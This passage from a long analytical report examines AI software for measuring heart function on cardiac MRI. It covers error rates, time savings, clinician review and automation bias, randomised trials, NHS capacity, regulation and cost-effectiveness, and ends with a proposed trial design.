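Other researchers have studied the right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs. In the Sheffield study, right ventricular ejection fraction still predicted death after the team accounted for left ventricular ejection fraction, walking test results and catheter measurements. Applied Radiology's *Cardiac MRI Strain Metrics Reveal Predictive Insights for Heart Failure Risk* (2025) reports that right ventricular strain predicted heart failure among more than 45,000 UK Biobank participants, independently of the usual risk factors.

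Several talks at the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 31 August 2026 compared measurements of the right ventricle with patient outcomes. A speaker from City St George's presented *AI-derived right ventricular ejection fraction for mortality prediction and subclinical dysfunction* (2026). Researchers from Semmelweis University in Budapest presented *Reduced right ventricular ejection fraction predicts incident heart failure and mortality* (2026), on UK Biobank volunteers who did not already have heart failure. The society also lists a talk by Maleeha Rizvi, of King's College London, on AI measurements of the right ventricle and deaths among patients referred for routine MRI.

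The right ventricle is harder to outline because it is crescent-shaped and wraps around the left. In Schuster's study, the software and the reader agreed less closely on individual patients' right ventricular ejection fraction (intraclass correlation 0.70) than on their left ventricular ejection fraction (0.88).

Combining many measurements may help more than finding a better single one. The PREVENT equations estimate a person's risk of heart failure from clinical risk factors. *Extending the PREVENT Equations with Cardiac MRI* (2026) started with 82 MRI measurements from 39,069 UK Biobank participants and used a statistical method to discard those that added little to the prediction, which left 16. Adding these 16 to the equations raised the C-index from 0.760 to 0.821 in 11,538 people held back for testing.

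That gain of 0.061 is about fifteen times the AI figure's adjusted lead in November, but it comes from comparing MRI measurements with none, and the outcome was heart failure, which a heart scan should predict better than death from any cause. The test group also came from the same pool of volunteers as the training group. The ejection fraction of the left atrium, the chamber that fills the left ventricle, added most to the prediction in men, and that of the left ventricle added most in women. No clinic could measure 82 quantities by hand for every patient, so the gain may be a stronger argument for automation than a slightly better ejection fraction.

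### Models that learn from whole scans

All of these measurements require someone to decide in advance what to measure. Newer models learn more directly from the images. Researchers at UCL and elsewhere developed one such model, CineMA, for cine MRI. It learns what hearts look like and how they move by filling in hidden parts of scans, without human-drawn outlines. Developers can then adapt it to a task such as diagnosis using relatively few labelled examples.

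According to Imaging Technology News' *Trained on 300,000+ scans, AI matches specialists in diagnosing many heart conditions* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania team trained a model to link more than 300,000 MRI clips, from about 20,000 patients, with their radiology reports. The model estimated ejection fraction about as accurately as experts and diagnosed 39 heart conditions, with AUCs as high as 0.97. When the team ran it on more than 40,000 scans, it flagged 112 previously undiagnosed cases of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy.

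Software that only measures the heart draws an outline, and a clinician can see whether the line is in the wrong place. A model that goes straight from images to a diagnosis can use patterns that an outline doesn't capture, such as unusual movement of one wall, but its mistakes are harder to spot. A model trained on radiologists' reports can also learn their shared errors, because a condition they regularly miss would be missing from the reports too.

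These tests mostly measured how well the model recognised disease, so they do not show whether such a model would predict survival better than a measured ejection fraction. The Pennsylvania team plans studies that follow new patients. It has also released the trained model free for academic use, so other researchers can run it on their own scans and compare its results with their patients' outcomes. They cannot do this with the London group's trabecular software.

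## Errors, speed and clinician review in hospital use

A person looking at a scan can usually see when the heart software has misplaced an outline, so its developers can count errors as well as measure precision. In the three counts they have published, the share of images with an error was 0.21%, then 0.6%, then 0.08%. These figures are not evidence that the software got worse and then better, because the team changed both the definition of an error and the patients between counts.

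| Count | Smallest error included | Images with errors | Patients with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 test | 5% of heart volume | 72 of 34,486 (0.21%) | Not given |
| 2026 precision paper | 1 ml | 184 of 29,680 (0.6%) | 55 of 1,594 (rounded), 60 of 1,594 (trabecular) |
| November 2026 survival study | Unclear | 0.08% | About 1% |

In the healthy 145 ml ventricle described earlier, 5% is about 7 ml, whereas the second count included errors just over 1 ml. If the software wrongly adds 7 ml to the frame where that heart is emptiest, the ejection fraction drops by about 5 percentage points. Adding 1 ml lowers it by 0.7 points, well within the normal variation between two scans. Many of the errors above 1 ml probably would not have changed anyone's treatment, although Joy and colleagues call them all clinically significant.

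A program's error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *Clinical assessment of an AI tool for measuring biventricular parameters*, a radiologist reviewed another MRI program's outlines in 251 cases and disagreed at least slightly with 40% of them. The disagreement was moderate or worse in about 9% and major in 0.5%. The program produced no outline in one case.

The two counts also covered different patients. The 2022 count combined the Pittsburgh patients with the repeat scans, which had already been through a quality check. For the 2026 count, a radiologist and a cardiologist reviewed the scans of consecutive patients scanned at Barts Heart Centre over 12 weeks, including those with blurred images.

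Even with a fixed definition, people disagree about what counts as an error. Two observers separately checked 533 of the software's results with rounded outlines. Both found errors in the same 10 patients, and only one found errors in another 5. The error rate was 1.9% if both observers had to agree and 2.8% if one was enough.

The error rate per patient matters more to a hospital than the rate per image, because one bad slice can make an ejection fraction inaccurate. In the Barts count, the rate per patient was about 3.5% with rounded outlines and 3.8% with trabecular ones. The paper gives 3.4% and 3.6%, slightly lower than the rates calculated from its own counts. O'Sullivan reports the November figure of about 1% of patients without saying how large a mistake had to be to count. At the Barts average of 19 images per patient, the November study would have had about half a million images,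 and it is also unclear whether anyone looked at all of them.

To find out whether the software has improved, the team would have to run each version on the same scans and apply one definition. In 2022 it compared its own software with Circle's commercial program in this way. On the repeat scans, observers found errors in 9 of 5,058 images from the group's software and 89 from Circle's, mostly missing outlines at the base of the heart. One observer, Moon, had helped to develop the group's software.

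### What goes wrong

Two-thirds of the errors at Barts were at the base of the heart, where the valve makes the edge of the ventricle hard to place. About a quarter were at the tip, and 8% were in the middle. *A comparison of vendor artificial intelligence solutions for automated post-processing* reports that experts' outlines also vary most at the base and tip, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion about an unclear boundary.

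Other errors happen because the network has to use one of its three labels even when a pixel shows something else. In the 2022 test it labelled a flat clot on the ventricle's wall as muscle, and fluid around the heart as blood inside it. A patient with a clot may need blood-thinning drugs, but a doctor could not detect the clot from the ejection fraction.

Artificial valves can distort the image around them, and in one patient at Barts this pulled the outline out of place. In another, the tip of the ventricle had stretched into an aneurysm, a thin-walled bulge, and the trabecular network outlined only half of the chamber. An error like that can be serious. Suppose a ventricle holds 250 ml and pumps out 80 ml, for an ejection fraction of 32%. If the software misses an aneurysm that holds 100 ml of that volume and does not contract, it will measure 80 ml pumped out of 150 ml, or 53%, and a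 patient who might need a defibrillator will appear to have a nearly normal heart.

Unusual hearts cause more than their share of errors because the network's training data contained few or none of them. Unlike the network, a clinician can identify a deformity they have never seen before from the other views and the patient's history. Extreme anatomy and severe image artefacts together accounted for 20% of the errors at Barts, although both are uncommon. The other 80% were in more ordinary scans, so checking only patients with known deformities would miss most errors.

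Joy and colleagues left out patients with congenital heart disease, who were also missing from the training scans. They also left out incomplete scans and real-time cine imaging, a faster technique that hospitals often use when a patient has an irregular heartbeat or cannot hold their breath. The error rate in these groups is probably higher. Siemens made all three Barts scanners, and the software did worse on other makes, according to the regulator's summary described earlier.

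Joy told O'Sullivan's interviewer that errors in the November study went in both directions. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* tested two ultrasound programs with a more worrying pattern. For noisy or atypical images, they tended to give normal-looking ejection fractions, between 50% and 70%, whatever the true value. Such a program would miss weak hearts in the patients who are hardest to scan. The London software calculates ejection fraction from outlines, so it may not share this tendency.

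### How much time the software saves

Some hospitals already use the software on patients. Joy and colleagues built it into MRI scanners using Gadgetron, a framework that processes images as the machine collects them. The analysis runs while the patient is still in the scanner, so the results are ready when a clinician opens the scan to report it. By the time of the 2026 paper, the team had applied both the rounded and trabecular versions to thousands of patients. The early results could also let a radiographer spot a missing or badly placed slice and repeat it before the patient leaves.

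O'Sullivan reports that the software takes 2 to 3 seconds per patient, compared with about 13 minutes for an expert. The software's figure is computing time, while the 13 minutes is how long clinicians typically took to draw and correct the outlines in the 2022 test, where half of the analyses took between 9 and 19 minutes. The 260-fold difference between 3 seconds and 13 minutes therefore doesn't measure the time saved in practice. If a clinician checks the software's outlines, the time saved depends almost entirely on how long the check takes. The 2022 version took 20 seconds to run, but the extra seconds would make no practical difference to a clinician who opens the scan an hour later.

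*Fully automated quantification of left ventricular volumes and function in cardiac MRI* timed a different program and the expert review of its results. The program took 8.4 seconds to run. An expert took a median of 110 seconds to run it, check the frames, slices and outlines, and make any corrections. Measuring by hand took a cardiovascular imaging fellow 3.5 minutes and a radiology resident almost 9, so the 13-minute figure may be high for some hospitals.

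The table shows what 1,000 scans would involve, assuming checking and correcting each scan takes either 110 seconds or, more cautiously, 5 minutes. The totals are approximate because they treat typical times as averages.

| Time to measure one scan by hand | Hours for 1,000 scans by hand | Hours saved if checking takes 110 seconds | Hours saved if checking takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 217 | 186 | 133 |
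| 8 minutes 45 seconds | 146 | 115 | 63 |
| 3 minutes 30 seconds | 58 | 28 | None (25 hours lost) |

A hospital where measuring takes 13 minutes would save a lot of time under either assumption. A hospital with fast readers would save much less, and could lose time if they checked the AI's measurements slowly. These hours cover only the measuring. The clinician still has to do the rest of the report, such as looking for scarring or faulty valves.

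### Checking every result or only some

In its release, the university proposes expert review of the AI's measurements "where needed". Joy went further in the interview that O'Sullivan reproduces and said a clinician should "review every result and remeasure where needed". The release may be a loose summary of the same idea, but a hospital that followed it literally could leave most results unchecked.

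Checking everything takes a lot of time for the number of errors it finds. At 110 seconds each, 1,000 checks take about 31 hours. If 1% of patients have an error, that is about three hours of checking for each affected patient. At the Barts rate of about 3.5%, which is based on a lower threshold for an error, it is a little under an hour.

A hospital that checks only some results needs a way to choose them before anyone has looked at them. *Algorithmic Guardrails* describes an ultrasound program that flags scans likely to produce unreliable estimates and does not measure them, which improved the results for the remaining scans. A hospital could also flag ejection fractions close to a treatment threshold, where a small error matters most. But neither an impossible-value check nor a threshold check would catch the aneurysm in the example above, because 53% is an unremarkable result, so someone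 has to look at the outline.

The study of aortic valve patients described earlier, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fully Automated CMR Function Quantification for Optimized Risk Stratification*, addressed the same choice. Correcting the outlines did not improve risk prediction for the group, but individual ejection fractions could differ by as much as 12 points in either direction, and the researchers concluded that visual review was still important. Joy's proposal therefore seems safer, at least until someone tests an automatic flag on this software and shows that it catches the serious errors.

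Clinicians who review every scan can also correct too much. The expert in *Fully automated quantification* made minor corrections in 80% of cases, and Schuster's team corrected 63%. Both figures are far higher than the share of Barts patients with an error. A clinician who adjusts the line in most scans will put back some of the variation that the software removed, so it would be sensible to redraw clear mistakes and leave small differences alone. Joy and colleagues say most of the significant errors were obvious and easy to correct.

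### Whether clinicians catch the errors

A busy clinician who expects the software to be right may overlook an error that is obvious to someone looking for errors. The best evidence from heart imaging comes from ultrasound. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 3,495 stored scans to a first measurement by AI or by a sonographer, the specialist who normally takes the images. A cardiologist then reviewed each measurement without being told its source, and mostly could not tell.

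The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 points in 16.8% of the AI group and 27.2% of the sonographer group. They moved 1.3% of the AI's figures across the 35% threshold for a defibrillator, compared with 3.1% of the sonographers'. Fewer changes could mean that the AI's measurements were better or that the cardiologists were less critical of them, but the cardiologists were blinded, so they are unlikely to have favoured the AI's figures because they came from AI. The final figures in the AI group were also slightly closer to those another cardiologist had reported at the original scan.

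The trial still gives a reason for caution, because cardiologists' final figures were closer to the measurement they were reviewing than to the original cardiologist's. In the AI group, the average differences were 2.8 and 6.3 points. In the sonographer group, they were 3.8 and 7.2 points, a pattern He and colleagues attribute to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A plausible but wrong measurement could therefore survive review whether a person or a program made it. Cardiologists took 54 seconds to review an AI measurement and 64 to review a sonographer's, so most of the time saved was the two minutes sonographers spent making the initial measurement.

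Clinicians can also trust AI too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave five cardiologists 200 heart ultrasounds, half from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI identified all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists identified 79.4% without its help and 83.8% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, because none of them consistently accepted its advice. Their reluctance was somewhat reasonable, since the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases as probably severe. Some of the researchers work for Echo IQ, which makes the software.

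The clearest evidence of over-reliance on AI comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises other experiments in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

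Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested an arrangement closer to first-line use, in which a radiologist checked a first reading by either AI or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made it. Checkers corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew who had made the first reading and 13.6% when they did not, which is an argument for labelling AI measurements clearly. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did and the checkers did not catch enough of them.

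A misplaced outline on a heart scan is probably easier to spot than a wrong judgement about a mammogram, because the clinician can compare the line with the edge of the muscle. But the heart software's errors are much rarer than those in the breast experiments, and it is hard to stay alert for rare errors. At an error rate of 1%, a clinician who reads ten heart scans a day would come across one about every two weeks.

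Researchers could test this directly by planting wrong outlines among real ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for scans of the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, and half of the scans had a false AI finding. A realistic heart study would need far more scans, because at an error rate of 1% each clinician would have to read about 1,000 to see ten errors.

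## What trials and cost studies would have to show for NHS use

The study's team wants the NHS to adopt first-line use, in which the AI makes the first measurement and a clinician then checks it. Their argument depends on four premises: the software measures ejection fraction at least as well as a clinician, it is faster, it is cheap, and the clinician's check limits the effect of its errors.

The first premise is well supported for comparisons with routine reports, but less so for comparisons with a careful expert. The software draws outlines faster, but how much time a hospital saves depends on how long the outlines take to check. Computing costs very little, but a hospital also has to pay for a licence, installation and training. The evidence for the premise about checking comes mostly from experiments with other kinds of scan.

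Even if all four premises are true, patients may be no healthier. The new figures would have to change some patients' treatment, and those changes would have to improve their health at an acceptable cost to the NHS. A more modest case for the software is that it saves staff time and does no harm. That would require evidence of real savings and of safety, but not of better health.

### What better precision could change

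Take a patient whose true ejection fraction is 37%, just above the usual threshold for a defibrillator. As an illustration, assume bell-curve errors of the sizes found in the repeat-scan test, 3.4 points for the clinician and 2.6 for the software. The chance of a reading at or below 35% is:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{35 - 37}{SEM}\right)$$

By this calculation, the clinician would misclassify about 28 of every 100 such patients, and the software about 22.

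The gain depends on the software having no constant error. If it reads 2 points too low, as the 2022 comparison with clinicians could mean, its readings for this patient would centre on 35%, and half would be at or below the threshold. The harm from that error would far outweigh the benefit of the extra precision.

Most patients have ejection fractions far from the 35% threshold. If about 1% of scanned patients have a true ejection fraction at each percentage point around 35%, which is a guess, errors of these sizes would put about 27 patients in every 1,000 on the wrong side of the threshold with the clinician's figure and 21 with the software's.

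Putting fewer patients on the wrong side of the 35% line need not mean fewer deaths. Patients with ejection fractions of 34% and 36% have much the same risk, so giving a defibrillator to one instead of the other saves few lives. The mistakes the software avoids would be about four points from the line on average. Suppose a defibrillator prevents five deaths per 100 patients at 31% and three per 100 at 39%. Redirecting 100 devices from the healthier group to the sicker one would then prevent two deaths. With six fewer misplaced patients per 1,000, half on each side of the line, it would take more than 30,000 scans to redirect 100 devices.

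That calculation favours the software because it assumes that every patient who measures below 35% gets a device. In practice, doctors also consider symptoms and other illnesses, and they may repeat a borderline scan. Rare large errors, like the missed aneurysm in the earlier example, could matter more than all these small ones.

### What randomised trials have measured

The 2023 trial by He and colleagues compared AI with sonographers on ultrasound by measuring agreement between readings. The AI had learned from 144,184 videos at Stanford, and the team tested it on scans from a different hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Cardiologists had already reported those 2019 scans for the patients' care, so the trial could not show whether a better reading helps patients. The AI also lost its advantage on poor images, where cardiologists changed its figures by an average of 4.2 points and the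 sonographers' by 4.3.

Trials of AI-read electrocardiograms (ECGs) have also counted diagnoses. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity and does not measure ejection fraction, but a neural network can learn ECG patterns that tend to accompany a low ejection fraction. The first such trial, from 2021, randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to see the AI's results or give usual care. Doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*.

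The extra diagnoses came largely from better selection of patients for ultrasound. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among patients whom the AI flagged as high-risk, 49.6% had an ultrasound when the doctor saw the flag and 38.1% when the doctor did not. Across all patients, ultrasound use hardly differed between the two groups.

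Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported a similar trial in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. It covered 13,631 hospital inpatients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5%. The trial also counted deaths and found no significant difference, with 4.3% of patients dying within 30 days in the AI group and 4.5% in the other group (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). Thirty days is very little time for a new diagnosis to lead to treatment that extends life, so this result is weak evidence either way about longer survival.

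*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. AI raised the rate of new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The paper rates the certainty of this finding as high in its text but low in its table. The low rating seems more accurate, because the clinicians knew which patients had an AI result and the Nigerian trial also used a digital stethoscope.

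The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither the American nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show a benefit to patients. The task in both trials was also easier than the one the MRI software faces. They looked for people with an undiagnosed weak heart, whereas a patient who has had a heart MRI already has an ejection fraction from a clinician, and the most the software can do is improve on that figure.

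A large British trial suggests that a tool can work well without changing care. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, describe AI-enabled stethoscopes as performing robustly in detecting heart failure. In the trial, 96 general practices with 701,933 patients received the stethoscopes and training, while 109 practices with 851,242 patients continued usual care. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that detection of heart failure did not rise significantly.

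Another British trial, TARTAN-HF, offered heart failure screening to people with diabetes and another risk factor, but its results are hard to credit to AI. Within six months, 24.9% of those offered screening had been diagnosed with heart failure, compared with 1% of the control group, according to pharmaphorum's *One in four diabetics has undiagnosed heart failure; study*. The programme included a consultation, a blood test and fast-track referral as well as AI-assisted ultrasound, and systematic screening for a common disease will find more cases even without AI. Us2.ai, which makes the ultrasound software, helped fund the trial.

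*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, published by Ong, Johnson and Leeson in August 2026, reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI in heart care. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main measure, but this was mostly a step in care, such as a diagnosis, and about two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year. In one pooled analysis of health outcomes, AI that helps doctors make decisions from images reduced major cardiovascular events by about a quarter (risk ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96). The reviewers rated the certainty of their findings as low or very low, but the pooled result is some evidence that AI in heart imaging can improve outcomes when it changes what doctors do.

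The randomised trials of AI in cardiac MRI are about how the images are taken. *Automated vs manual cardiac MRI planning* (Glessgen, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned patients in Geneva to have their slices positioned with prototype AI software or by hand, and recorded scan times and procedural errors. Three of the researchers worked for Siemens, the scanner maker. Imperial College London is running a double-blind trial in which 150 participants have both AI-planned and radiographer-planned images. It was still recruiting in May 2026, according to Decentrialz's *Artificial Intelligence Delivered Cardiac Magnetic Resonance*. No trial appears to have randomly assigned MRI patients to have their treatment based on either an AI's or a clinician's measurement of ejection fraction.

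### Where the NHS is short of capacity

The fullest count of heart MRI scans in the UK uses data from 2018. Keenan, Captur and colleagues (2021) reported it in *Regional variation in cardiovascular magnetic resonance service delivery across the UK*, using a survey answered by all 82 units in the country. The units performed 114,967 clinical scans in 2018, 15% more than the year before and about five times as many as a decade earlier. The number is probably higher today.

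The survey found 351 consultants (230 cardiologists and 121 radiologists) reporting these scans, an average of about 330 scans each per year. If the software replaced 13 minutes of measuring with a 5-minute check, it would save each consultant about 44 hours a year, or roughly an hour a week.

Saving an hour a week would be useful, but it would not necessarily shorten the wait for a scan. Keenan's team found that the typical unit's average wait from referral to scan was 41 days, and that 30% of units averaged more than six weeks. Clinicians usually draw the outlines after the patient has left, so faster outlining could bring reports forward without freeing any scanner slots. The Imperial trial addresses a more likely bottleneck, the shortage of experienced radiographers.

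Access to scans also varied widely. London had 4,256 scans per million people, Wales had 396, and the wait in Northern Ireland was 180 days. Measurement software does not help patients who cannot get a scan, but it might help a small unit with few experienced readers more than it would help a London teaching hospital.

### Permission to sell and a decision to pay

Mycardium already has permission to sell its MRI software in several markets. The FDA cleared 1CMR Pro in November 2024 as "substantially equivalent" to products already on sale, a route that does not require evidence that the software improves patients' health. Hardian Health says it also helped the company obtain European CE marking for the product as a class IIb device, and its register lists 1CMR Lite with the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator. A manufacturer has to register a device before selling it in Britain,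 but registration does not mean the NHS should buy it. The version in the November study may differ from the products on sale.

The American clearance does not cover using the AI measurements for children, people with a known congenital heart abnormality or anyone with a pacemaker, even one that is safe in an MRI scanner. In the British survey, 60 of the 74 units that answered the question scanned patients with pacemakers or defibrillators. Hospitals that followed the American terms would have to keep measuring the excluded patients' hearts by hand, and would need staff who stay in practice at doing so.

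The closest thing to a British funding decision concerns ultrasound. In May 2026, NICE's *Recommendations* on four AI ultrasound products, including Mycardium's EchoConfidence, called for more research before the NHS pays for them. Much of the evidence came from old scans, often at one hospital with one operator, and many studies left out complex cases and poor images. The November MRI study also used old scans, but it would do better on the other points because it included consecutive patients from several hospitals.

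NICE asked for evidence on the time staff spend reviewing the AI's findings, how often the software fails, whether it causes harm, and whether time savings lead to more appointments or shorter waits. It did not ask for a better correlation with survival. In December 2026, the British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026) announced that a different heart AI tool, which estimates heart attack risk up to a decade ahead, had been approved.

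### What the cost studies assume

NICE's *Committee discussion* includes a cost model for EchoConfidence, which costs £4.26 per scan in total. In the model, the software saves £3.14 per patient overall and adds 0.0005 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), equivalent to a little over four hours of life in full health. For Us2.ai, which costs £7.70 per scan, the modelled health gain is the same but the overall cost rises by £0.92.

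The model depends heavily on the assumption that checking EchoConfidence's measurements takes almost no time. In a British community study, the software took 3.2 seconds to make measurements that took two human readers 553 and 587 seconds. The model treats almost all of that difference as time saved, which shortens a 45-minute appointment to 36 minutes and lets a clinic see 12 patients a day instead of 10. If checking took two minutes, the appointment would last 38 minutes and the clinic could see only 11 patients in the same working day, halving the gain. NICE's experts warned that checking could even make appointments longer.

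The model also assumes that AI does not change diagnostic accuracy, so all the health gain it estimates comes from shorter waits. Neither applies to MRI, where AI saves time after the scan and the claimed benefit is a better measurement.

Thao and colleagues used the 2021 ECG trial to model patients' lifetime costs and health. They estimated that the AI cost $386 more per patient than usual care and added 0.0139 QALYs (about five days of full health), or $27,858 per QALY. The number of diagnoses came from the trial, but the benefit of treatment came from other research. They assumed, for example, that 9.8% of people with an untreated low ejection fraction develop heart failure each year, compared with 6.5% of those on treatment. A similar model for MRI would need data on how many patients' treatment changes, which nobody has measured.

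There appears to be no cost-effectiveness study of automated heart MRI measurement. One would need these inputs:

- the cost per scan of the licence, installation, training and support
- the minutes a clinician takes to measure by hand, and to check and correct the software
- the number of patients who gain or lose a drug or device because of the new figure, and what each treatment costs
- the health gained or lost by those patients, in QALYs, including harm from errors that the check misses

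The result would be:

$$\text{Cost per QALY} = \frac{\text{software} + \text{checking} - \text{manual measuring} + \text{changed treatment}}{\text{QALYs gained}}$$

The time saving alone might pay for the software. If the MRI product cost the same £4.26 per scan as EchoConfidence and a consultant's time cost £2 a minute (both assumptions), the software would have to save just over two minutes per scan to cover its cost. A hospital that went from 13 minutes of measuring to 5 minutes of checking would save about £12 per scan. A hospital with a fast reader, whose time fell from 3 minutes 30 seconds to 1 minute 50 seconds, would lose about £1 per scan.

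### A trial that would settle the question

A trial could randomly assign patients at several NHS hospitals, with scanners from different makers, to AI-first or clinician-first measurement. In the AI-first group, a clinician would check the outlines and correct clear mistakes. In the other group, a clinician would measure as usual while the software ran with its results hidden from the clinician, so that every patient had both figures. The investigators would name the software version and outlining convention in advance, and people with no stake in the company would run the analysis.

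The main results would be the total time clinicians spent on each scan and the treatments patients started over the following year. A panel of experts would review every scan where the two figures fell on opposite sides of a treatment threshold, along with a random sample of the rest, without knowing which figure came from the AI. Their review would show how often each method put a patient on the wrong side of the threshold and how many serious errors remained after the check. The trial could settle the modest claim that the software saves time safely, and provide most of the data still missing for a cost study.

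Showing fewer deaths would be far harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio (HR) at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly this many deaths:

$$D = \frac{4 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln HR)^2}$$

The table converts deaths into patients using the November study's death rate, 13% over a median of 5.6 years:

| Reduction in the risk of death | Deaths needed | Patients needed |
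|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 | 22,000 |
| 5% | 12,000 | 94,000 |
| 2% | 77,000 | 608,000 |

The number of patients in the last row equals more than five years of British heart MRI scans at the 2018 rate. Even a 2% reduction in deaths looks optimistic. In the defibrillator illustration above, the software prevented two deaths among more than 30,000 patients. Nearly 4,000 of those patients would die during that time, so the reduction was about 0.05%.

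A more efficient design would randomise only patients whose AI and clinician figures fall on opposite sides of a threshold. With the error sizes and the 1% guess used earlier, about 34 patients in every 1,000 would qualify at the 35% line. Each patient's doctor would see one of the two figures and treat accordingly, and investigators would follow deaths and hospital admissions through NHS records. About half the patients in each group would still fall below the line, so any difference in deaths might be small, but it would no longer be diluted by the other 966, who would probably get the same treatment with either figure.
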